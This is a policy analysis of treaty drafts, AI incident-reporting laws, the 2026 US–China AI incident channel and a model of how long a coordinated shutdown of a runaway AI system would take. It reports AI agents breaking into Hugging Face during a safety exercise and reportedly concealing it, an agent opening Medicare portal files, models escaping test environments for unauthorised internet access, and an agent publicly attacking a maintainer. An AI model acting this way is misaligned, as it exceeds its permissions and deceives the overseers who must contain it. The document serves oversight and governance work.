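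Miotti would have states ban developing, possessing or using anything above the limit, so members would have to shut down systems that were already running. Scher and colleagues would restrict only further training and let people keep using existing models. They acknowledge that governments would also have to control use once somebody has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, which is the kind of system a coordinated shutdown would have to deal with. Controlling its use would take more invasive measures than they propose.

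Miotti's draft also contains something close to a shutdown plan. Each state would prepare an emergency plan for halting dangerous AI work quickly, for example by stopping a training run as it crosses the limit or by cutting off online access to a dangerous model. States would have to test these plans regularly, which would show them before an emergency whether they had the legal power and technical means to act. National leaders would share a hotline, and developers would have to report dangers through a similar channel.

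But each state would write its own plan and decide for itself when to use it, and the draft sets no common timetable. States would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Miotti leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

A computation limit has the same weakness as the 7% trigger in the oil-sharing agreement, since it measures something countable instead of the danger itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need only about a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability. At that rate, a system that once took 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^22 after three years, well under the limit.

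Miotti would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the limit. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes training more efficient, because progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. An annual conference could revise the limit months too late after such a jump.

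### A council of two and a director with thirty days

The California draft gives emergency powers for such cases to a Director-General, who would head the technical body running the agreement. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the computation limits, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, or the boundaries of the banned research. These changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved them.

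This pre-delegated authority covers rules and does not let the Director-General order a state to switch off a running system. It is also unclear whether the United States or China could cancel a change within the thirty days. The draft gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and the commentary says this includes rapid decisions. If the veto also covers emergency changes, such a change would last only until either country objected.

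The technical body could halt only training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Each of these runs would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a disagreement between the inspectors would prevent it from starting. The technical body could order a pause if the system showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

In most other parts of the draft, disagreement on the Council would protect the accused state. The Council could send inspectors to a suspicious site only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. If the Council did agree, the host government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

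Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours. The AI draft has the opposite default. Copying the convention's rule would have made the draft stronger on paper, although no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

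The draft would also give a government accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the chemical treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that even five days may be too long for AI.

A state that could not wait for any of this could act alone if it had credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence in breach of the agreement. It could sabotage the project over the internet, seize the chips or bomb the data center, though only as a last resort. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action. Scher and colleagues include this provision because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement, and because they expect states to protect themselves whether or not a treaty allows it.

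Under this draft, the fastest way to stop a system is therefore for one member to attack it. The clause is aimed at violations, not at accidents in permitted systems, but the member considering an attack would judge which had happened. This could discourage honest reporting, because a government that had lost control of a system might reasonably worry that its report would be used as evidence for an attack.

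When the draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues (2026) still judged that governments lacked the political will to adopt it.

### Safety institutes as judges

The Existential Risk Observatory proposes letting technical experts decide whether to pause AI development. Developers above a computation threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management, overseen by an international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes' role would resemble the WHO Director-General's power to declare an emergency, but they could also act on their findings by pausing development.

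The institutes already employ people who test advanced models, so they could probably assess a warning faster than diplomats. But they mostly depend on companies to give them access voluntarily, and they advise governments instead of giving orders. The Existential Risk Observatory itself points out that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. China was not a founding member of the institutes' network in 2024.

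The institutes would also need to know what counts as unacceptable. The Observatory cites the American nuclear regulator's goal that a reactor's core should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate that figure from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. Nobody has an accepted way to calculate a similar figure for loss of control over an AI system, so the institutes would have to rely on judgement, as the WHO's committee did in January 2020, when its members disagreed.

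The scientists in Venice asked only that national safety authorities commit, through an international body, to registering advanced models, reporting incidents, and agreeing on tripwires and contingency plans. They did not specify where the tripwires should be or what a state would have to do when a system crossed one. The statement's main value is that prominent Chinese and Western researchers both signed it.

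### Having a text ready for the crisis

Governments have shown little interest in adopting any of these proposals. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House in March 2026, doubt that this will change until a disaster makes inaction too damaging. The United States and China put national advantage first, and private companies hold most of the information and technical skill. A crisis can briefly weaken the governments and companies that would otherwise block an agreement, but the opportunity passes as attention moves on.

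They base this on three earlier crises. In the 2008 financial crisis, all the major economies were losing money at once and central banks and finance ministries already existed. Stricter international rules for banks followed. In 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, until an independent researcher stopped it by registering an internet domain. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed elsewhere because no international institution had jurisdiction. Covid-19 was the largest of the three, but governments blamed each other for it and built little that lasted.

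Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the harm is undeniable and falls on all the major powers alike, the field has trusted experts, and institutions for cooperation already exist. Three cases chosen for their differences can illustrate this theory but not test it. An AI accident could also easily fail to meet these conditions. If a model from an American company caused the damage, Beijing would have an obvious country to blame, as would Washington if the model were Chinese.

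They set three conditions for a ready text to be useful. States must agree beforehand on its core, which includes the main obligations, the technical and political wording, and a general approach to compliance. The text must be modular so that governments can choose the parts that fit the crisis. Existing bodies must be ready to enforce it, alone or alongside new ones. They would also add "red lines", agreed limits that would trigger certain procedures if breached.

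A ready text would not bind states to act, and Wilkinson and colleagues concede that its use would still depend on political will at the time. Their approach also lets states postpone the hardest questions, including enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty, until they approve the text. Governments postponed the most difficult part of the Pandemic Agreement in much the same way, and that part then held up the whole treaty. If states adopt the AI text only after a first disaster, it can help only with later ones.

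Their proposal for domestic law avoids much of this difficulty. Governments would give themselves emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions, with judicial oversight. Officials could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict an AI system's operation. A host state with such a law could act in the first emergency, even without a treaty. Other host states would not have to do the same, but the law would remove some of the delay in the decision interval.

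### Eight criteria and ten incidents

A binding trigger may still miss the emergency it was written for. Gomez and colleagues tried to find out how often that would happen by running documented incidents through their own criteria, much as security teams rehearse an attack on paper. They asked whether each incident would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence, and then changed details to see when the answer would change. They had started with 27 possible criteria and narrowed them down to eight questions, which they ask in order:

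1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is the incident excluded, for example because it concerns a military system?
3. Did AI help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the system?
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that they should be assessed together?
5. What harm did it do, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
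6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Is the damage permanent, with effects in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

As with smallpox under the health rules, if the answer to the third question is yes, the incident goes straight to international coordination, even if nobody has been harmed. Otherwise, coordination normally requires harm that reaches one of the top two levels and crosses borders. Near misses and cross-border incidents with less severe harm lead to an alert.

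The five escalated cases were a spying campaign in which state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude, the flood of sexualised images from Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. The three discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot in India in which AI's role was unconfirmed, the Israeli army's use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria exclude the targeting case because they follow existing exemptions for military systems. The nuclear-weapon states obtained a similar exception in 1986.

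One of the two alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into a database of 1.5 million access tokens in less than three minutes. The other, the loss-of-control case, concerned an AI coding agent that had researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who rejected its code. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

An alert seems about right for that incident, because the harm was small and governments had no need to act together. The incident is therefore a weak test of how the criteria would handle a system that was copying itself from country to country. But it does show that the third question, whether the developer has lost control, is hard to answer if nobody knows who the developer is.

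Two of the escalations, the Grok images and the psychological harm, are less secure than they look. Gomez and colleagues report that both escalated once the team assessed many small cases together, although neither reached the fourth level of severity in any single category of harm under the scale's definitions. Both scored at the third level in several categories, but the method has no way to add these up. The result seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement, and another team might have decided differently.

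Gomez and colleagues derive three layers from these difficulties. The lowest is data, meaning who can observe what. The next is definitions, which settle what counts as an incident and how to grade the harm. The top layer is trigger logic, which consists of thresholds and decision rules. A gap in one layer causes failures in those above it.

In an AI emergency, private companies largely control the bottom layer. A developer may see its system helping with a weapon, or its weights being copied off its servers, but not the damage that follows elsewhere, while the victims see the damage without knowing its source. Developers also have the least reason to report what they see, which is why Gomez and colleagues want reporting to be mandatory. An AI company would be in much the same position as the Soviet government after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, since it would know the most about the accident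 and suffer the most from announcing it.

### Reporting laws that wait for harm

Some places already require AI incident reporting, but Gomez and colleagues found four design faults in the rules. The most serious for a shutdown is that most triggers require confirmed harm. The European Union's AI Act counts an event as a "serious incident" only if harm has already happened, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, counts stolen weights or a loss of control only if harm such as death or injury follows. The law's one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

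The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the Act, goes somewhat further. Under the code, companies must report serious security breaches, including the escape or theft of a model's weights, within five days. They have two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, ten days after a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

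Most of these deadlines are longer than the 72 hours the health regulations allow for assessing and reporting an urgent outbreak. Under either law, a report does not by itself require the developer to stop the system or the authorities to warn host states on other continents.

The other faults matter to different degrees:

- **Assessing incidents one at a time.** SB 53 refers to a single incident and has no rule for adding incidents together. The EU's rules on digital security in finance require firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause. Without such a rule, ten governments might each record one minor intrusion and not realise that the same system was behind them all.
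- **Thresholds that are hard to apply.** Before a company can report a violation of European fundamental rights, it has to work out which obligations apply and what a breach would look like in its own data. SB 53 has clear numbers, but its catastrophic threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The EU's financial rules use lower figures, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.
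- **Treating continuous harm as an event.** OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such harm has no start or end, so a trigger based on its presence would go off permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud.

An AI system's escape from its developer usually has a definite starting point, so continuous harm is the least urgent of these faults in a shutdown. It could matter if people lost control gradually, by handing one decision after another to AI.

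### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Many proposals for AI borrow from nuclear treaties. Miotti used the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as one of his models, and the preamble and several articles of the California draft follow it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has supported an AI agency similar to the IAEA.

Critics of the nuclear analogy note that inspectors can measure uranium, while an AI model fits on a few disks and can be copied without removing the original. Governments built and owned the first nuclear weapons, so they could negotiate over them, but private companies build most advanced AI, and hundreds of millions of people use it every day. The dangers of nuclear weapons were clear after 1945, whereas experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Even so, the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not enter into force until 1970.

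Scher and colleagues answer that chips are the scarce material in AI. Training the strongest models takes thousands of them, they are expensive, and only a few companies can make them. The draft would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen of these chips running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly complete a banned training run.

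Scher and colleagues also think the precedents show only that states can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work for AI. That is a reasonable position, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, an AI treaty would have to do much better than the treaty it imitates.

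The analogy to nuclear inspections is much stronger for training a model than for running one. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the proposed compute limit, but the finished model runs on a single H100. Chip inspectors could probably find the data center that trained such a model, but not every machine that later ran a copy. Nuclear inspections are a useful guide for a coordinated shutdown only while the AI system stays inside monitored data centers.

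## 2026: AI incidents and the US–China channel

### Two breaches in one summer

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems at least twice. One group of agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. Another agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites both as examples of incidents that a warning system between governments would have to cover.

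| Incident | Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | An OpenAI agent opens files | 0 |
| | 10 September | The Australian government receives word of it | 84 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI agents begin the attack | 0 |
| | 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| | 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| | 20 July | OpenAI traces it to its own agents and moves to contain them | 9 |

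Hugging Face detected the attack within five days of its start, while OpenAI took nine to find that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the exercise. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 700 joined the attack. Reuters reported that these agents also tried to conceal what they had done. A developer may therefore learn of a loss of control later than an outsider does, even when it is supervising the system itself.

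The four days from 16 to 20 July were the assessment phase. Hugging Face knew what had happened but not who had done it, and OpenAI had records that could show who was responsible but had not yet connected them to the attack. OpenAI then decided alone and started containing the agents the same day. No government had to agree, so the case provides no evidence about how long several governments would take to decide.

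A notification treaty would have saved little time here. Both companies are based in the United States, so no warning had to cross a border before somebody could stop the agents. A domestic rule might have saved most of the four days if it had required the authorities to pass the victim's report to every large developer and ask each to check its own systems. A treaty could do the same when the victim and the developer are in different countries.

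The Australian case is the stronger argument for a treaty. The 84 days cover both detection and notification, and are close to the 87 that China took to report SARS. How much earlier the warning would have come under a treaty depends on when OpenAI noticed the breach. If it knew on the first day, a 72-hour limit like the one in the health regulations would have brought the warning forward by 81 days. If it found out only a day or two before 10 September, the limit would have made no difference, and better monitoring would have been needed instead.

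Australia seems to have had no equivalent of the radiation monitor at Forsmark. A portal's records may show only what looks like an ordinary visit, so the victim's government depends more on the developer's honesty than Sweden did on Moscow's.

### Calls for a notification treaty

In September 2026 an article in the American magazine Foreign Policy proposed an AI equivalent of the 1986 convention on early notification. According to a summary by the Iranian news agency Mehr, governments, AI developers and companies that supply computing power would report serious cross-border incidents to each other through a common channel. Each would name a person responsible for managing an incident and give victims the technical information they need. The article also draws on reporting systems for aviation safety and cybercrime.

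Its main example is a French company attacked by an AI agent whose model runs in data centers in the Gulf. The company may know only that a powerful intrusion came through somebody else's infrastructure. The French government then has very little time to work out whether it is dealing with criminals, an AI test that has escaped control or a foreign intelligence operation. If it guesses wrong, it may impose sanctions or retaliate with a cyberattack.

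A government that stays silent about a runaway AI system risks retaliation for something it did not order. This gives it a reason to warn others promptly that the Soviet government lacked after Chernobyl, because nobody would have mistaken the cloud for an attack. The technical information would matter more than the warning itself, since a government that had ordered an attack would also claim it was an accident, and the other government might not believe a bare warning.

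Including companies also departs from the 1986 model, under which only states have a duty to warn. The change puts that duty on those who have the evidence, and it suits a field in which France, India and Japan are building powerful models and anyone with enough computers can run the freely available Chinese ones. But a treaty normally binds companies only through each country's own law. The government in the Gulf and every other host state would have to pass laws requiring their data centers to report.

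Others called for international rules in broader terms. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) cited technology executives' warnings as grounds for urgent international legal work on AI. A day later, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argued that governments had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once led the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban. Epidemics are a mixed precedent, though, because dozens of governments disregarded the WHO's advice in 2009 and 2014.

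The security experts Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals focused on the military danger shortly before the Washington summit of September 2026. Both belong to a US–China dialogue on AI that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they fear that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave the other government minutes to decide whether it was under attack.

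Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" the same way, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy.

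Jiang's third proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack. Over the hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last category would let an official call before the assessment was complete, as under the Early Notification Convention.

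Existing hotlines between the two countries give some reason to doubt that a channel for AI would work in an emergency. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Reuters, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A channel for AI would face the same delay unless its staff had advance permission to send and receive warnings.

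The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests starting with voluntary measures modeled on the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange military information, announce large exercises and consult when tension rises. In an AI version, states could begin by giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems and agreeing on procedures for communicating about incidents. Exercises would at least give officials practice in using the communication lines.

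An essay in Foreign Affairs, which Minval Politika published in Russian, doubts that the summer's incidents will produce the political pressure that a lasting system needs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that their models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet, but these events were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage. After Chernobyl, governments across Europe were testing milk. The timing so far supports the essay. Governments had two finished texts four months after Chernobyl, while the United States and China were still discussing how to set up a channel four months after the Hugging Face attack.

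### The Washington summit

Both governments had their own reasons to want a channel. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argued that Chinese scepticism about AI risk talks was giving way to worry that American firms might develop powerful cyber tools and keep them from China while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks remained exposed to them. Beijing could therefore gain from a protocol on misuse, escalation and crisis communication, although it also saw AI agents as a chance to overtake the United States.

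On 20 September, during talks with Chinese officials to prepare for Xi's state visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea of an alert system for AI incidents. The proposed system would cover incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Arab48 reported that Bessent mentioned the dangers of uncontrolled agents and of cyberattacks by non-state groups.

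Trump did not want the talks to lead to restrictions. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

The summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observed that day. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet with two decisions on AI, and the Chinese government confirmed them on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. They are nearly identical:

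| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government kept "AI". The difference is probably harmless, since American officials use the two terms for the same thing. Researchers, however, reserve "superintelligence" for something that does not exist yet. If the two governments turn these sentences into rules, they will need to make clear that the rules cover an ordinary AI agent breaking into a website.

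Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, also set a limit on the dialogue, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A bilateral channel fits that position but leaves out every other country, so even a line between Washington and Beijing that worked perfectly would not have warned Canberra in June.

### The channel compared with the 1986 convention

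Even the undemanding Early Notification Convention fixes much more than the two AI texts do.

| | Early Notification Convention, 1986 | US–China texts, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state | An "incident", with no definition |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with more information "promptly" | None |
| Contact point | Each party names an authority and keeps a line open at all times | None named |
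| Information owed | A list covering time, place, cause, size, likely course and protective measures | None specified |
| Who receives the warning | States that are or may be affected, directly or through the IAEA | The other government |

An agreement to set up a channel also does not oblige either country to use it. A government that hides a serious accident violates the 1986 treaty, but if the United States or China kept quiet about a runaway AI system, the other could object without being able to claim a treaty breach.

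The announced channel covers warning. No published text commits either government to stop an AI system, to consider a request to stop one, or even to reply to an alert. The channel could speed up notification between the two host states, and perhaps assessment if officials on both sides exchanged technical evidence, but it would not change who decides whether to stop a system.

Some of the gaps are easy to fill. The two governments could exchange the names of contact points in an afternoon, and they could model the list of what to report on Article 5 of the convention: which system, when, where its copies are running, what it has done, and what the developer has tried. Agreeing on a trigger will take longer, because it determines how often each side has to admit to a failure.

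### Reporting duties and thresholds

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments first need domestic rules that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents to each other. He also expects the channel to need technical staff, who could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

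The order matters because a government cannot pass on an incident it has not heard about. The Australian breach suggests that a company may take a long time to discover or disclose an incident abroad. Existing American law might not have helped, since a developer could probably have read California's harm-based statute as not requiring a report after an agent opened files in Australia. The White House has been reluctant to add rules. If that continues, what the United States can share through the channel will depend on what companies choose to tell the government.

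China has placed AI within the arms control department of its Foreign Ministry, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles, so Beijing has an office with experience of such arrangements. In Washington, responsibility is spread among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. But the Chinese office may still have to wait for the leadership's approval before it can send a message, as Freeman's account of the earlier hotline suggests.

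Experts also disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo's trigger would require an alert for a breach like the one in Australia if it happened in China or the United States, while Chan's probably would not, because opening files injures nobody. Chan's would produce fewer alerts and be easier for governments to accept, but the warning would come only after the damage was done, a fault Gomez and colleagues also found in existing reporting laws. Under Triolo's, several companies' accidents in a single summer could each have required an alert, perhaps enough to make alerts routine.

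A combination might work better, with any unauthorised access by an agent leading to a short message between technical staff, and only serious harm or a continuing loss of control going to ministers. Sisson separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She also thinks the two leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

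Triolo adds that the channel could stay useful in periods of tension but will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange. A useful warning might reveal what a model can do, where it runs and which weakness it exploited. A confidentiality clause like the nuclear convention's might not reassure an AI developer, because the warning would go to its main competitor's government.

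Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest result in September may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to make concessions. He still considers the talks useful for building confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied at first if each side explained how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

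### Shenzhen and after

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the two sides would use the next round to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He repeated that they had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. A report of the speech by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) described the channel as something Washington still hoped to build with Beijing. The dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted.

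A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Relations had worsened in the meantime. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

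Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. According to the Chinese account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to address AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, reported a promise of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

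The most specific result was an oral agreement on military AI. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA found that neither government included this in a written statement. The agreement goes beyond the principle that Xi and Joe Biden endorsed in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but because it is only oral, it gives officials little to apply during an incident.

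BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed that the two leaders had also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks confirm this, so it is safer to treat the claim as unverified. Bloomberg's report does not mention the incident channel. By late November, neither government seems to have announced that the line was working or said who would answer it or which incidents it was for. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

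## How much time each model would save in a shutdown

No group of governments has ever shut down an AI system together, so there are no response times to compare. An invented case can at least show where each kind of agreement would save time. In this one, a developer loses control of an AI system that runs in four host states. Every figure is an assumption or follows from one:

- The system runs only in these four states, and stopping it requires all four to act.
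- Each state has the legal power and the technical means to stop its own share, which takes its operators 4 hours.
- The developer notices the problem 12 hours after it begins.
- Without an agreement, the developer's government takes 48 hours to warn the other three.
- When the warning arrives, the evidence puts the probability of real danger at 5%, and the odds double every 12 hours after that.
- Once the governments are convinced, each needs 24 hours on average to approve an order.

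The second assumption is generous, since Perez found that few countries have rules on who can stop an AI system.

### Why states wait for one another

Suppose that shutting down an AI system would cost a state C, and would prevent a loss of L if the system is dangerous. If the probability that it is dangerous is p, the expected loss from leaving it running is pL, so a shutdown is worthwhile once p is greater than C/L. A state that earns little from the system might have a threshold of 0.05, while one whose banks and hospitals depend on it might have a threshold of 0.4. Their governments can therefore agree on p and still disagree about whether to shut the system down.

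The odds of danger, p/(1 − p), are 0.053 at the first state's threshold and 0.667 at the second's. This 12.7-fold increase takes about 3.7 doublings, or 44 hours. The second state therefore acts almost two days after the first, even though neither government has been careless or dishonest. If the other two states have thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, they act 13 and 27 hours after the first.

This assumes that a state can prevent the loss by shutting down alone, but here its shutdown prevents nothing unless the other three states also act. A government that puts the chance of that at q should act only when p exceeds C/(qL). If q is one half, the most reluctant state's threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and p takes another 31 hours to reach it. If q is below 0.4, that state never acts, however strong the evidence becomes. An agreement that makes governments confident that the others will act can therefore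 save time even if it contains no deadlines. The comparison below assumes that every government already trusts the others to follow, so it underestimates the delay without an agreement.

### The slowest of four

The next delay is government approval. The four governments are assumed to work independently, with approval times that follow an exponential distribution averaging 24 hours. Most governments answer sooner than the average, but a few take much longer, and a government that has not answered yet will still take another 24 hours on average.

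The first approval arrives after 6 hours on average (24/4), the second 8 hours later (24/3), the third 12 hours after that (24/2), and the last after another 24. The total is 50 hours, almost half of it spent waiting for the last government. One time in ten, the four approvals take more than 88 hours. With eight host states, the average would be 65 hours. If the same shocking event hurried all the governments, the average would fall towards 24 hours.

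Deemed consent after 6 hours limits the wait to 6 hours. On these numbers, all four governments would answer within that time in only about one in 400 emergencies, so most of the consent would come from silence. Real governments would probably answer faster if they had a deadline. The limit doesn't help if a government refuses. If each had a 10% chance of refusing, at least one would refuse in about a third of emergencies.

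### The four models

The first model is a duty to warn, like the one in the 1986 convention. The second adds an official who can declare an emergency and advise governments, as the WHO's Director-General can. The third is consultation by consensus, as in NATO, and in the fourth, action goes ahead unless a vote stops it. All four include a duty to warn, which members fulfil within 6 hours. The official declares an emergency when p reaches 0.2, roughly the right threshold for someone who weighs the costs and losses of all four states equally.

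| Hours | Detection | Notification | Assessment | Decision | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 12 | 48 | 44 | 50 | 4 | 158 |
| Duty to warn | 12 | 6 | 44 | 50 | 4 | 116 |
| Declaration with advice | 12 | 6 | 27 | 50 | 4 | 99 |
| Consultation by consensus | 12 | 6 | 44 | 14 | 4 | 80 |
| Action unless a vote stops it | 12 | 6 | 27 | 6 | 4 | 55 |

The duty to warn shortens only notification, by 42 hours. At Chernobyl, notification took most of 68 hours, so a government that honored such a duty would have saved more than 42 hours.

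A declaration saves another 17 hours of assessment if the most reluctant state accepts the official's finding instead of making its own. The advice is not binding, so that state may wait until it is convinced, in which case the declaration saves no time. An official can also be slower than the governments. The WHO, for example, took 138 days to declare an emergency over Ebola.

Consultation gets governments working on their approvals while the evidence is still coming in, though it does not persuade the reluctant state any sooner. The most cautious state calls a meeting as soon as the warning arrives. By the time the last state is convinced, 44 hours later, all four approvals are ready about half the time, and the average remaining wait is 14 hours. With a single objection, the process can take any length of time. Which of these two models is faster also depends on the numbers. If the odds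 doubled only every 48 hours, assessment and decision together would take 158 hours with a declaration and 176 with consultation.

Under the fourth model, operators in all four countries carry out standing orders to shut down 6 hours after the official's finding, unless three of the four governments vote to stop them. This cuts the decision time from 50 hours to 6 and the total time by about two thirds. It also requires the most from governments, since each must instruct its operators in advance to obey a finding it might dispute at the time. Russia and China did not accept such a duty when the sanctions on Iran returned after 30 days.

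None of the four models shortens detection or execution. That hardly matters when the two together take 16 hours, but if the developer took 30 days to notice the problem, even the strongest agreement would shorten the whole emergency by only about 12%. A delay that long is realistic, since the Australian government heard about the Medicare breach after 84 days.

### Vague triggers in the laboratory

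The calculation assumes that an official can tell when p reaches 0.2. A real agreement would use words such as "serious incident", which governments can interpret differently. Economists have studied a related problem in laboratory experiments in which groups must work together to avoid a disaster without knowing how much effort is enough.

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 10 chips costing €0.10 each and up to 10 costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a much larger sum, €15 in the basic version. Before contributing, each student announced a target for the group and a pledge of their own, neither binding.

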